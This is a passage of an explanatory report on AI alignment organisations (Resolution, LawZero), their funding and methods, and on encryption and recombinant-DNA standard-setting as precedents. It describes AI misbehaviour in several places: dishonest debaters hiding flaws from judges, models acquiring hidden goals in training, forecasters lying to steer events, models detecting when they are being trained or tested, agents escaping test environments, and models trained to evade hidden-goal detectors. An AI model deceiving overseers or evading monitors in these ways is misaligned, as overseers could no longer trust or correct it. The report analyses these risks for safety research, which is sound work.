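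An earlier discovery about debate came from an experiment at OpenAI, where Beth Barnes, who later led METR, had people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She found and fixed several ways for a dishonest debater to win, but could not stop dishonest debaters from hiding a flaw where neither side could find it. Theorists can now describe this trick mathematically and check new debate rules against it without waiting for a superintelligent debater. The prover-estimator rules that Irving helped design are one attempt to solve the problem, but he said in June that there was still no good solution.

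The founders expect automation to help theory more than experiments, because a proof provides a clear check on an AI agent's work. They concede that a proof about a toy model can't justify full confidence in a real one, and that automation may not work in time. Irving also co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues on how automated research can mislead people.

The founders chose to build one large organisation because they expect different theories to make up for one another's weaknesses. Timaeus studies how a network's behaviour develops during training, which may reveal when to intervene but not what behaviour to aim for. Debate could help with choosing that aim. The founders also think superintelligence could arrive in about three years, and separate groups that exchanged ideas every six months would get only six exchanges in that time.

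Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff by mid-2028, mostly in Berkeley. Each research director, working under Irving, will choose a team and run a research area with considerable freedom. The initial areas include learning theory, using AI to supervise AI, and agent foundations, which MIRI made its main work in 2013.

### Outside the companies

Joining a company would have given the founders access to frontier models and a close view of how developers train them. They decided against it partly because, as they put it, "we might need to yell". If they find mostly obstacles to alignment, they can publicise these obstacles more easily from outside a company.

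Irving later said he had phrased this badly, because it made yelling sound like a last resort. He wants Resolution to publish obstacles throughout its work and to celebrate them as much as successes. Complexity theorists already do this, and some of their best-known results show why whole families of proof techniques can't settle P versus NP, the most famous open question in their field. Resolution will publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could also be used to do harm. This is almost the reverse of MIRI's 2018 policy.

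Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed Resolution partly because its independence would let it raise the alarm about frontier companies. His praise was easy to give because Resolution hadn't yet criticised anyone, but it may help if Resolution later asks Anthropic for access.

The founders' other reason is that safety research at the companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. They fear that a researcher who joined a company to try something different would get drawn into urgent work on its next models.

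Irving's own description of the companies gives evidence for and against this claim. He says they all train models to have a good character, use AI to help supervise AI, and monitor the results. But Anthropic explains its values to its models and adds a few hard rules, whereas OpenAI uses many more rules and trains its models to defer more to people. The companies have also chosen quite different technical safeguards. Google DeepMind's published plan even includes debate, one of the methods Resolution wants to study.

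The companies use more than one method, but they seem to share the assumption that good behaviour in today's models will carry over to much stronger ones. If that assumption is false, all their methods could fail together. In that sense, the claim about too few bets is fair.

Irving also says the companies do hardly any theory. This is plausible, but he gives no count of projects or researchers, he left company research years ago, and he is trying to recruit theorists. He admitted he knew less about Google DeepMind's work on character than about that of the other two companies.

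The companies may be right to neglect theory. Machine learning has advanced mainly through experiments, and Irving accepts that alignment may too. But companies will pay for their own experiments anyway, so a donor who thinks theory has even a modest chance of success can probably add more by funding theory.

### $160 million from one funder

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution has a $108 million base and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers. Resolution will pay well above the norm for universities and non-profits, but won't match the shares that frontier companies offer. It doesn't plan any large training runs.

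If Resolution received the full amount and grew to 80 people, it would have $2 million per person, including computing costs. That is more than three times the average Alignment Project grant to a whole team.

Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. UK AISI took about five months after its deadline to award less than a quarter as much money. A quick decision makes sense if the founders are right about how little time is left, but six weeks isn't long to examine a plan this large. The conditions on the remaining $52 million concern hiring and computing, not research results, so Resolution won't lose that money for reporting that alignment is harder than people hoped, but it could also receive it without making much progress.

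Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution hopes to attract others once it has shown that its methods work, and it may try to raise more than $1 billion. Until it finds other funders, it has the same weakness as the smaller groups that rely on Coefficient Giving.

Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism could object that the money should have gone to advocacy for slowing AI down. Irving's own views support this objection. Asked when to slow down, he answered "Now", and he thought agreement among fewer than ten people, including company chiefs and national leaders, might be enough. MIRI spent $3.8 million on outreach in 2025, so $160 million would pay for 42 years of outreach at that rate.

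But a slowdown helps most if somebody uses the extra time. Irving suspects that the training methods that keep AI safe may be slower and more expensive, and that companies in a race wouldn't choose them. A government could require a method five times slower, for example, but only after somebody had found one and shown that it worked. A proof that current methods will fail would also give advocates of a slowdown better evidence than a survey of worried experts.

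These are good reasons to fund some theory, but not necessarily to spend the last $20 million on it. That sum would have paid for five years of MIRI's outreach and left Resolution with $140 million. Advocates may not have been able to use even $20 million well, though, because persuading ten powerful people doesn't depend mainly on money.

### An AI that predicts

LawZero instead traces the problem to how companies train models. They first train a model to imitate human writing, which is full of people who lie and seek power, and then reward it for answers that users like. Both stages can give the model goals that nobody intended, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls "implicit agency".

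Bengio's alternative, Scientist AI, is meant to have extensive knowledge but no goals of its own. Its central component is a Predictor, which takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the Predictor returns 0.05.

LawZero sorts the training data before training the Predictor on it. It treats measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven mathematical results as facts, and everything else as a record of who said what, and in what context. If a politician writes that crime is falling, the Predictor learns that the politician wrote it, and has to infer from other evidence whether crime is falling. It learns to explain the politician's words instead of imitating them.

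A forecaster who can influence events has another reason to mislead people. LawZero's example is a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make it come true. To remove this incentive, LawZero would score the Predictor only against a fixed set of data, never on what happened after someone acted on its answers. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of an answer if a user asked, but training would never have rewarded it for preferring one effect to another.

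A surrounding program screens each answer before the user sees it. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The program then has the Predictor estimate how likely serious harm is if the user sees that number and if the user doesn't. If releasing the answer would raise the risk too much, the program withholds it. LawZero wants to use the same approach to monitor companies' AI agents and block actions that are likely to cause harm.

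Bengio's team argues mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that, under certain conditions, this kind of training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, the Predictor would have to give many false answers that all served the same plan. Training would penalise those answers, with no reward to offset the penalty.

Suppose an accident happens 5% of the time, but a Predictor says 60% to frighten people. Under squared error, a common way of scoring forecasts, its average penalty would be 0.35, compared with less than 0.05 for an honest answer of 5%. If a Predictor lied like this during training, the higher penalty would push it back towards honesty.

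The argument covers only the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals. LawZero says the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the Predictor. It also depends on assumptions that the team still wants to test by experiment.

Excluding agents is a serious limitation, because most customers want AI that can do things for them. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the same podcast as Irving, reports that Bengio now believes he can turn the Predictor into a capable agent and keep the safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the design would be so safe in practice. A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, argues that if Scientist AI succeeded, it would run into the same alignment failures as agents. This could happen if someone kept asking a very accurate predictor which action would earn the most money and had a program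 carry out each answer, because the predictor and program together would be an agent.

Critics also worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late, because frontier models improve quickly and are expensive to match. A guardrail doesn't have to be as capable as the agent it monitors, since judging an action can be easier than planning it. But if the agent were far more capable, the Predictor might fail to identify the purpose of a harmful action and let it through because its estimate of the risk, though honest, was too low.

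There is little experimental evidence either way. The clearest experiment on LawZero's research page used existing, freely downloadable models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed a model's internal signals at one sentence, then asked it which sentence was affected. The models easily identified the right one, often with perfect accuracy.

After seeing some examples, the models could also distinguish two kinds of disturbance. Developers have used one kind in training and sometimes use the other when running a finished model, so a model might be able to detect whether it is being trained. The finding is important for anyone designing safety tests, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI would work.

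### Two governments as funders

LawZero began with nearly $30 million from the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, according to Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic ‘Scientist AI’ as a guardrail*. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million), about seven times its initial funding. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing centre in Canada.

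LawZero says it is a non-profit "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures", BetaKit reports. Non-profit status protects it from shareholder pressure, because it has no shareholders, but gives it much less protection from a government that can withdraw its funding.

The ministers' statements show what pressure to expect. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that AI should reflect Canadian values and interests, and the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, mentioned jobs and competitiveness. Their German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, spoke of technological sovereignty, according to LawZero (2026). These are ordinary government aims, but they aren't the same as solving alignment. If an American cloud provider offered better chips at half the price, LawZero would find it awkward to switch after promising Canada its own computing centre. Ministers will also want results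 they can show voters, and a working guardrail is easier to present than a paper explaining why the idea failed.

Having two government funders helps a little, because LawZero could lose one and keep about half the promised money. It also isn't part of either government, so no minister can order it to stop publishing, as the White House reportedly ordered CAISI to do. Its independence will depend mostly on the funding terms. A fixed payment schedule and a written right to publish without approval would protect it better than its legal status does.

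Governments could help choose the values. The Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but not whether the violation matters. Somebody still has to list the harms that the guardrail should prevent and decide how much risk is acceptable. Elected governments have a better claim to do this than LawZero's staff, as long as they do it publicly. If the list were secret, a government could use the guardrail to protect its ministers from embarrassment.

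### Permission to use frontier models

Resolution's founders are independent of the AI companies but plan to automate research with the companies' tools, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Ordinary customers can buy these, but the founders expect companies to withhold some of their best models for significant periods. The founders argue for building a large organisation partly because a company might refuse to share such a model with a non-profit that hadn't invested heavily in security.

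They also warned that a company might not be free to decide who gets access. Three months later, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI. Resolution may be less vulnerable to such requests because it is based in Berkeley, but it also has researchers in London and Melbourne.

Losing access to frontier models would affect some of Resolution's work more than the rest. A mathematician can use an older model, or none, to prove a theorem about debate, and Irving points out that researchers have already done useful work on models' personalities with small, freely available models. But if companies could use much better models than Resolution could, they could automate their research faster, and Resolution would struggle to keep up. Resolution would also need a company's cooperation to try its methods on a frontier model.

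LawZero depends less on permission during research, because it wants to build its own system on its own computers. It will need cooperation later, because a guardrail can block an agent's actions only if whoever runs the agent installs it. A company in a hurry may not want an outside system that slows down its product or refuses profitable requests.

### Budgets and computing bills

The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. At that rate, OpenAI would take less than three weeks to spend as much as Resolution's grant and LawZero's government funding combined. The gap has almost certainly grown since then.

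Most of OpenAI's computing goes into developing models and serving customers, so this doesn't mean that it does more alignment research in three weeks than the non-profits will do in years. A fairer comparison would use its spending on alignment alone, but OpenAI doesn't publish a comparable figure. Its Superalignment team reportedly never received the computing power it was promised. Theorists also need much less computing power than people who train frontier models.

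The comparison is more worrying for LawZero because it wants to build an advanced AI system of its own. If a guardrail has to stay nearly as capable as the most advanced AI systems to be useful, LawZero will need far more than C$300 million.

### Donations from AI shares

Resolution expects much more money for AI safety to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who get rich when Anthropic goes public. AI safety donors have invested in frontier companies before. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, also invested.

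A donor who still owns shares in an AI company loses money if a grantee's findings frighten investors or delay a product. Most donors to AI safety probably care more about safety than about that loss, but their grantees may still hesitate to publish such findings. Donors who sell their shares before they give no longer have this conflict, although they may remain loyal to former colleagues.

Selling also protects grantees from a fall in the market. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion in one company's shares and gives away 2% of its wealth each year. If the share price halves, its annual giving falls from $200 million to $100 million. A fall in AI share prices could lead several foundations that hold them to cut their grants at once. Many groups lost funding on a smaller scale when FTX collapsed.

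Anthropic employees who want to give money away can sell their shares after the public offering. The OpenAI Foundation has a harder choice, because its shares also help it control OpenAI. If it sold many of them to pay for independent research, the other shareholders could more easily remove the directors it appoints.

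## Encryption and recombinant DNA: two earlier records of standard-setting

Non-profits and companies are developing alignment methods, but somebody will also have to decide which methods are good enough and get developers to use them. Encryption and genetic engineering offer two precedents. A US government agency has set encryption standards since the 1970s, and much of the world now uses them. In genetic engineering, scientists stopped some of their own experiments in 1974, and the government body that funded most of the research then wrote safety rules.

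The encryption agency is NIST, CAISI's parent, which was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988.

### The 56-bit key

Encryption uses a secret key to scramble a message so that only someone with the key can read it. In the early 1970s, American banks and civilian agencies needed a reliable way to do this, but most of the country's experts worked in secret for the National Security Agency. The National Bureau of Standards asked the public for a method in May 1973 and received nothing suitable. It asked again in August 1974, and IBM submitted the design that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), according to Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The Bureau published the standard in January 1977.

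A DES key has 56 bits, each a 0 or a 1, so there are 2<sup>56</sup> possible keys, about 72 quadrillion. Anyone who intercepts a message can try them one by one, and each additional bit doubles the work. IBM had already designed a cipher called Lucifer with a 128-bit key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, cryptographers at Stanford, argued that 56 bits were too few. They estimated that a machine with a million chips, each trying a million keys a second, could try every key in less than a day and would cost about $20 million. An intelligence agency could afford that but most criminals couldn't, so critics suspected the NSA had wanted a cipher that only it could break.

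In 1976 the National Bureau of Standards held a workshop on how someone might build a machine to break the proposed encryption standard by trying every key. That September it invited outside experts to discuss the standard, at a meeting that Branstad, Gait and Katzke wrote up. The experts considered a 48-bit key unacceptable, a 56-bit key acceptable and a 64-bit key better, according to Smid (2021) in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, but the Bureau kept the key at 56 bits.

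The critics also distrusted the tables that DES uses to scramble data, because the government kept the reasons for their design secret. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated whether the NSA had interfered and found, in its *Unclassified Summary*, that the agency had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key but had not tampered with the design. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new way to attack ciphers and found that DES resisted it unusually well. IBM's Don Coppersmith later revealed that the designers had known about the attack since 1974 and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. For about 15 years, outsiders could not tell whether the NSA had encouraged a weaker key, helped to hide the reasons for a stronger design, or both.

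Finding a key could settle the argument about whether keys in the Data Encryption Standard (DES) were too short. In 1997 volunteers using thousands of ordinary computers found one in 96 days. In 1998 Deep Crack, a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000, took 56 hours. A year later Deep Crack and a network of volunteers did it in half that time. NIST then stopped supporting basic DES for many uses, but it did not withdraw the standard until May 2005, nearly eight years after the first public success. Smid, who led NIST's work on a replacement, recalls that organisations with a lot of DES equipment tended to favour renewing the standard at each review. Developers who had built their products around a weak alignment standard would have the same reason to defend it.

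DES also created a public field of expertise. *Data Encryption Standard*, NIST's history of the cipher, credits it with spurring the study of code-breaking, because researchers outside the intelligence agencies finally had a serious algorithm to attack.

### An open contest

In 1993 the government made its first attempt to replace DES when it announced the Clipper chip, a tamper-resistant device containing a classified cipher called SKIPJACK. Under a system called key escrow, officials with a court order could recover the key to any message. The government let five outside experts examine the cipher. They found no shortcut for breaking it, but few critics changed their minds. Companies doubted that foreign customers would buy a product that American officials could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories discovered a flaw in the escrow mechanism, and by 2001 the government had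 virtually abandoned the scheme.

NIST took the opposite approach in January 1997, when it proposed an open contest for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It had no money to pay outsiders for research and no power to make anyone use the result. It could offer the winner prestige and give everyone else interesting designs to write papers about. Smid says his team wasn't at all sure this would be enough.

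NIST also let outsiders help set the requirements. At a workshop in April 1997, 73 participants agreed that the cipher must support keys of 128 and 256 bits, so nobody could accuse the government of choosing keys short enough for it to break. With the same speed and luck as in its 1998 search, Deep Crack would need about 30 billion billion years to find a 128-bit key.

By the deadline in June 1998, NIST had received 21 entries, of which 15 were complete. They came from ten countries, and the entrants included IBM, Deutsche Telekom, a Costa Rican company and several groups of academics. Each entrant had to publish the full design with working code and an analysis of known attacks, and let everyone use the cipher royalty-free if it won.

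The entrants then tried to break one another's ciphers. When the designers presented their entries in California that August, audience members suggested attacks on the spot. By the second conference, in Rome in March 1999, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15.

The cryptographers could also compare ciphers that nobody had broken. These ciphers repeat a scrambling step, called a round, many times, and researchers attack simplified versions with fewer rounds. To use invented numbers, a 16-round cipher has a large margin of safety if the best attack breaks only eight rounds, but if it breaks 15, a modest improvement could break the full cipher. The cryptographers could therefore tell that a cipher was at risk before it failed completely.

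At the end of the Rome conference, participants said which ciphers should advance. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, got 77 votes in favour and one against, while LOKI97, an Australian entry, got one in favour and 86 against. NIST treated this as informal advice, but the five most popular ciphers became the finalists. In April 2000 a representative of each finalist had to name the best rival design. Rijmen chose RC6, and the other four chose Rijndael, provided it had more rounds. NIST did not change the number of rounds, announced Rijndael as the winner that October, and approved the final standard in December 2001.

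AES now protects Wi-Fi connections, stored files and web traffic, and the NSA allows it for classified documents. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. A NIST-sponsored study estimated the economic benefits at 29 to nearly 2,000 times the cost. The range is wide because the higher figures are extrapolated from a survey of 169 respondents, but even the lowest is a very good return.

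For alignment, how the work was divided is as interesting as the result. NIST, a government body, led the effort without doing most of the research. It organised the contest and made the decision, while companies and universities designed the ciphers at their own expense and people with no stake in a particular entry helped to check them.

NIST also had some luck, because the NSA never reported a classified weakness in any of the entries. Before the contest, NIST's staff had asked themselves what they would do if it did. They might have had to reject a cipher without saying why, which could have destroyed confidence in the contest. They discussed this with the NSA, found no good answer, and went ahead hoping it wouldn't happen.

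### A generator with a hidden key

In June 2006 NIST published a standard for generating the random numbers that computers need to create encryption keys. One of its four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), came from the NSA.

A generator like this starts with a small amount of true randomness and stretches it by calculation. At each step, it uses a secret number, called its state, to produce an output and a new state. Computers share some outputs openly when they set up a secure connection and use others as secret keys. Nobody who sees an output should be able to work out the next state, because the state determines all later outputs.

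Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is a set of points that satisfy a certain equation, with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Multiplying a point by 7 means adding seven copies of it. Computers can quickly multiply a point by an enormous number, but nobody knows a practical way to work out that number from the starting point and the result.

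If the state is s, the generator works out two points:

- sP, whose x-coordinate (its horizontal position) becomes the next state
- sQ, whose x-coordinate becomes the output, after the generator drops the first 16 bits

The weakness is that there is always a number e for which P = eQ. Anyone who knows e can multiply the output point sQ by it to get e × sQ = s × eQ = sP, the point that contains the next state.

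To illustrate this with ordinary numbers, let P be 15, Q be 5 and s be 7. The next state is 7 × 15 = 105, and the output is 7 × 5 = 35. Somebody who knows that e is 3 can multiply the output, 35, by 3 to get the next state, 105, without knowing s. With ordinary numbers, anyone can find e by dividing 15 by 5. On the curve, nobody can do that division, but whoever chose the points could have picked a secret number d first, calculated Q as dP, and then easily worked out e from d.

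Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this at a conference in August 2007. The 16 missing bits offer little protection, because the attacker has only 65,536 possibilities to try. About half of them match a point on the curve, and each of those gives one candidate for the next state. The attacker compares the candidates' predictions with the next few bytes of output and discards the ones that don't fit. Shumow and Ferguson didn't know e for the official points, so they tested the attack with a Q of their own. Their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, report that 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state in every trial. Shumow and Ferguson stressed that they were not accusing NIST of putting a back door there on purpose.

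Later researchers tried the attack on real software, again after substituting points whose secret they knew. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reports that a small research cluster took less than three seconds to break a connection that used one version of RSA Security's software, and about three hours for Microsoft's in the harder of two cases.

### Warnings that NIST didn't act on

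People inside the standards process had noticed the problem earlier. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, emailed a colleague on the industry committee to ask where Q came from. The colleague replied that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key", which is the secret an attacker would need. He added that the NSA had vetoed a safer way of generating Q and had told him not to discuss it publicly. Ferguson reported the attack to the committee in 2005. In 2006 outside cryptographers showed that Dual EC's output wasn't properly random.

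NIST responded by adding an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but advised them not to. Its certification rules also required the official points, so a company that replaced Q with a safe point could not get its product certified. After the 2007 presentation, NIST wrote to Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who had criticised the standard, saying it had no evidence anyone had the secret numbers and would not withdraw the method.

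Dozens of commercial products included Dual EC, though most cryptographers had assumed that nobody would use an algorithm thousands of times slower than the alternatives. RSA Security had made it the default in its widely used BSAFE software. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default.

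NIST advised against using Dual EC as soon as the September reports appeared. In April 2014 it removed the method from a draft of the standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST 2014). It published the final revision in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency knows e, but cryptographers had good reason to drop the method either way.

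Outsiders tested Dual EC about as well as they had tested the entries in the AES contest. They found a serious flaw, published it and explained how to fix it, at no cost to NIST. A flaw like this would have eliminated an entry from the contest, but NIST dropped Dual EC only after a leak from an intelligence agency six years later. A public test is therefore useful only if the body that sets the standard will act on a failure.

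According to Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, the causes were that NIST had relied on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves that it lacked, and that the small group writing the standard had ignored or played down outside criticism. In a draft note from the time, he asked "one of the NSA guys" to check a passage because he had reached "the limit of my competence". The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), recommended that NIST hire more technical staff, hold open contests where possible, and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. NIST adopted new procedures in 2016. Kelsey thought that procedures alone would mostly not be enough, and put more hope in independent expertise and a change of culture.

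An agency that set alignment standards could easily end up where NIST was in 2004. If the frontier companies supplied the models, the tests and most of the people who understood them, the agency would have to trust the companies' advice, however honest its own staff were. A credible standard would require in-house experts, and CAISI's present budget won't pay for many of them.

### Rainbow and SIKE

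A sufficiently large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, so in 2016 NIST began another open contest to find replacements. It accepted 69 candidates, and by mid-2021 it had narrowed them to seven finalists and eight alternates.

One finalist was Rainbow, a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. In February 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM Research in Zurich published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. His program took an average of 53 hours to recover the secret key for the version meant to provide NIST's lowest security level. Anyone with that key could forge signatures.

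SIKE, one of the alternates, lasted a little longer. NIST advanced it to a further round of study on 5 July 2022. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, broke it before the end of the month. Their program found the key for the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack used a 1997 theorem from a branch of mathematics that SIKE's designers hadn't thought to apply. The designers accepted that their method was insecure.

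On 13 August 2024, NIST published its first three post-quantum encryption standards and urged system administrators to start switching to them (*NIST Releases Post-Quantum Encryption Standards*, 2024). Two of the standards rely on the same kind of mathematical problem and the third on a different kind, so a single discovery is less likely to break all three.

The breaks were decisive because they were easy to check. Anyone could run Beullens's program and see it recover the key, so nobody had to trust him or weigh his credentials against those of Rainbow's designers. But surviving such attacks is much weaker evidence of security than a break is of insecurity. Specialists had studied the idea behind SIKE, which dated from 2011, for more than ten years before two people broke the scheme with a theorem that had been available all along.

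### The 1974 moratorium and Asilomar

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated a simple way to join pieces of DNA and copy them in bacteria, so many more laboratories could soon try such experiments.

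In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the moratorium.

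About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the moratorium with safety measures that were stricter for experiments judged riskier, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, promoted the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents, which is said to have helped them agree.

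The moratorium worked better than one might expect among scientists competing for discoveries. But it covered only certain experiments and was expected to last only until the planned meeting, and the field was small enough that most of its leaders knew one another. In the AI pauses of 2026, by contrast, each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, while its competitors kept going.

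### Containment, and who had to follow the rules

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set out four levels of physical containment.

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice in an open laboratory |
| P2 | Restricted access, warning signs, and care to avoid spreading droplets |
| P3 | Air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, and safety cabinets for risky steps |
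| P4 | Airlocks, showers and changes of clothing, sealed cabinets, and treatment of all waste and exhaust air |

They also set three levels of biological containment for *E. coli*, based on Brenner's idea. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, which already survived poorly in the gut. An EK2 strain had to be so weak that no more than one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. An EK3 strain had to pass further tests in animals and people. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama developed the first EK2 strain, which needed nutrients that the human gut doesn't supply.

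Scientists could use stricter physical containment to make up for weaker biological containment, or the reverse. To copy random pieces of primate DNA, they needed either a P4 laboratory and an EK2 strain, or a P3 laboratory and an EK3 strain. For most other mammals, P3 and EK2 were enough. The guidelines banned a few experiments, including releasing the new organisms into the environment.

Outsiders could check the EK2 limit, just as they could check the key length of DES. Sceptical scientists could grow the strain under the conditions found outside the laboratory and count the survivors. The containment level required for each experiment was more of a guess, because in 1976 nobody knew how dangerous most of the experiments were.

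The NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants because it isn't a regulator. Universities had to set up safety committees, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose funding. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without permission.

Private companies without NIH money didn't have to follow the guidelines. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend them to industry, but none passed. After a public argument about a new laboratory at Harvard, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed a board of residents to study the risks, and in 1977 it adopted an ordinance that applied to companies as well as universities. In 1980 the NIH added a voluntary scheme for companies.

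The race to make human insulin shows how unevenly the rules worked. In 1978 a Harvard team under Walter Gilbert had to fly to a military research site in England to use human DNA in a P4 laboratory, the strictest level of containment. The scientists working with Genentech, a new Californian company, avoided that requirement by assembling their insulin gene from chemicals, and they won the race. Companies mostly followed the guidelines voluntarily, though, because an accident or a scandal could have brought the legislation they had just escaped.

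### How the NIH relaxed the guidelines

The NIH loosened the rules in 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments needed no special containment. It had evidence to support this. In one experiment, NIH scientists put DNA from a virus that easily infects mice into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which didn't become infected. Because the rules were conditions on grants, the NIH could change them without waiting for Congress. Banks and agencies that depended on DES had resisted a stricter standard, but few scientists wanted to keep stricter containment than necessary.

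It is hard to say whether the guidelines prevented any harm. If the experiments were never very dangerous, the guidelines mostly delayed research and made it more expensive. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted the moratorium. Its defenders reply that nobody could have known in advance how dangerous the experiments were, and that careful rules helped the public accept the research. Both sides are probably right, but neither can point to an accident that the guidelines caused or prevented.

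Asilomar is a weaker model for choosing values. The organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, two of the subjects that most concerned the public. The scientists who would benefit from the research wrote most of the recommendations. The Cambridge board had a better claim to speak for the people living near the laboratories, and it still let the work go ahead.

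### Could outsiders test alignment?

Two fields are a small sample, and people remember them partly because things turned out fairly well. A history of social media or financial regulation might support a different conclusion. But in both fields, people could test a claim without trusting the person who made it, and in genetic engineering the rule-maker could also withhold money.

Some parts of alignment have such a test. If a developer says its model won't help anyone build a weapon, an outsider who gets it to do so has disproved the claim as clearly as Beullens disproved Rainbow's security claim. An agent that leaves its test environment likewise disproves a claim that it was contained. Hidden aims are much harder to test for, because a model, unlike a cipher, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

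Cryptographers also agree that a cipher is broken if someone can recover a key or read a message with much less work than its designers claimed. Alignment researchers have no agreed definition of failure, so a model could pass one group's test and fail another's.

Outside researchers' limited access to frontier models is a further obstacle. Cryptographers assume that an enemy will learn how a cipher works, so they design it to stay secure as long as the key is secret. NIST could therefore require every entrant to publish its design. A frontier company that published its model weights would be giving away its main product, and perhaps a dangerous tool as well. A researcher who wants to look inside a frontier model needs the owner's permission, which Beullens did not need to study Rainbow's published design and break it with a laptop.

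An open contest could still work for alignment methods that people can try on smaller public models, such as detectors of hidden aims. The organisers could train a secret goal into 50 models, leave another 50 alone, and test whether each entrant's detector can identify the altered ones. If the best detector found 45 of the 50, the organisers could add a second stage modelled on the AES contest, publishing the detector and inviting everyone to train models that get past it. If it then found only 20 out of 50, everyone could see that the method wasn't ready and why.

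Such a contest would cost little compared with an international laboratory, and a government body would be well placed to run it because it has nothing to sell. Academics, non-profits and companies could all enter. But a goal planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training, and a detector that works on small models may fail on a frontier model, so the winning detector would still need testing inside the companies.

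Standard-setting contests are also slow. The AES contest took almost five years, and the post-quantum contest took about eight to produce its first standards. If NIST had started an AES-length contest when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it would finish in early 2028. A standard that specified a particular model's behaviour would be out of date long before then, but a standard for how to test a detector might last longer if someone kept attacking it.

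### Who could withhold the money?

The NIH had power over genetic engineers because most of them needed its grants. Alignment funders have the same power over universities and non-profits. Coefficient Giving or UK AISI could, for example, require grantees to follow a testing standard. But funders don't have this power over frontier companies, which get their money from customers and investors. Private firms were a small part of genetic engineering in the 1970s, when the field depended on public grants, whereas in AI they train the most powerful models.

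Investors could also impose conditions on a company, but the resulting delays might reduce the value of their own shares. A government that pays for computing could do the same, but only with developers who need its help.

Governments have more influence as customers. Federal agencies need encryption that meets NIST's standards, so companies that want to sell to them get their products certified and often sell the same products to everyone else. This helped AES spread even though NIST couldn't force the private sector to use it. A government could similarly refuse to buy any AI system that hadn't passed an agreed alignment test. This would influence a company only as far as the company wanted the government's business. The government would also have to want the test. In 2026 the Pentagon used its position as a customer to press Anthropic to remove limits on its technology.

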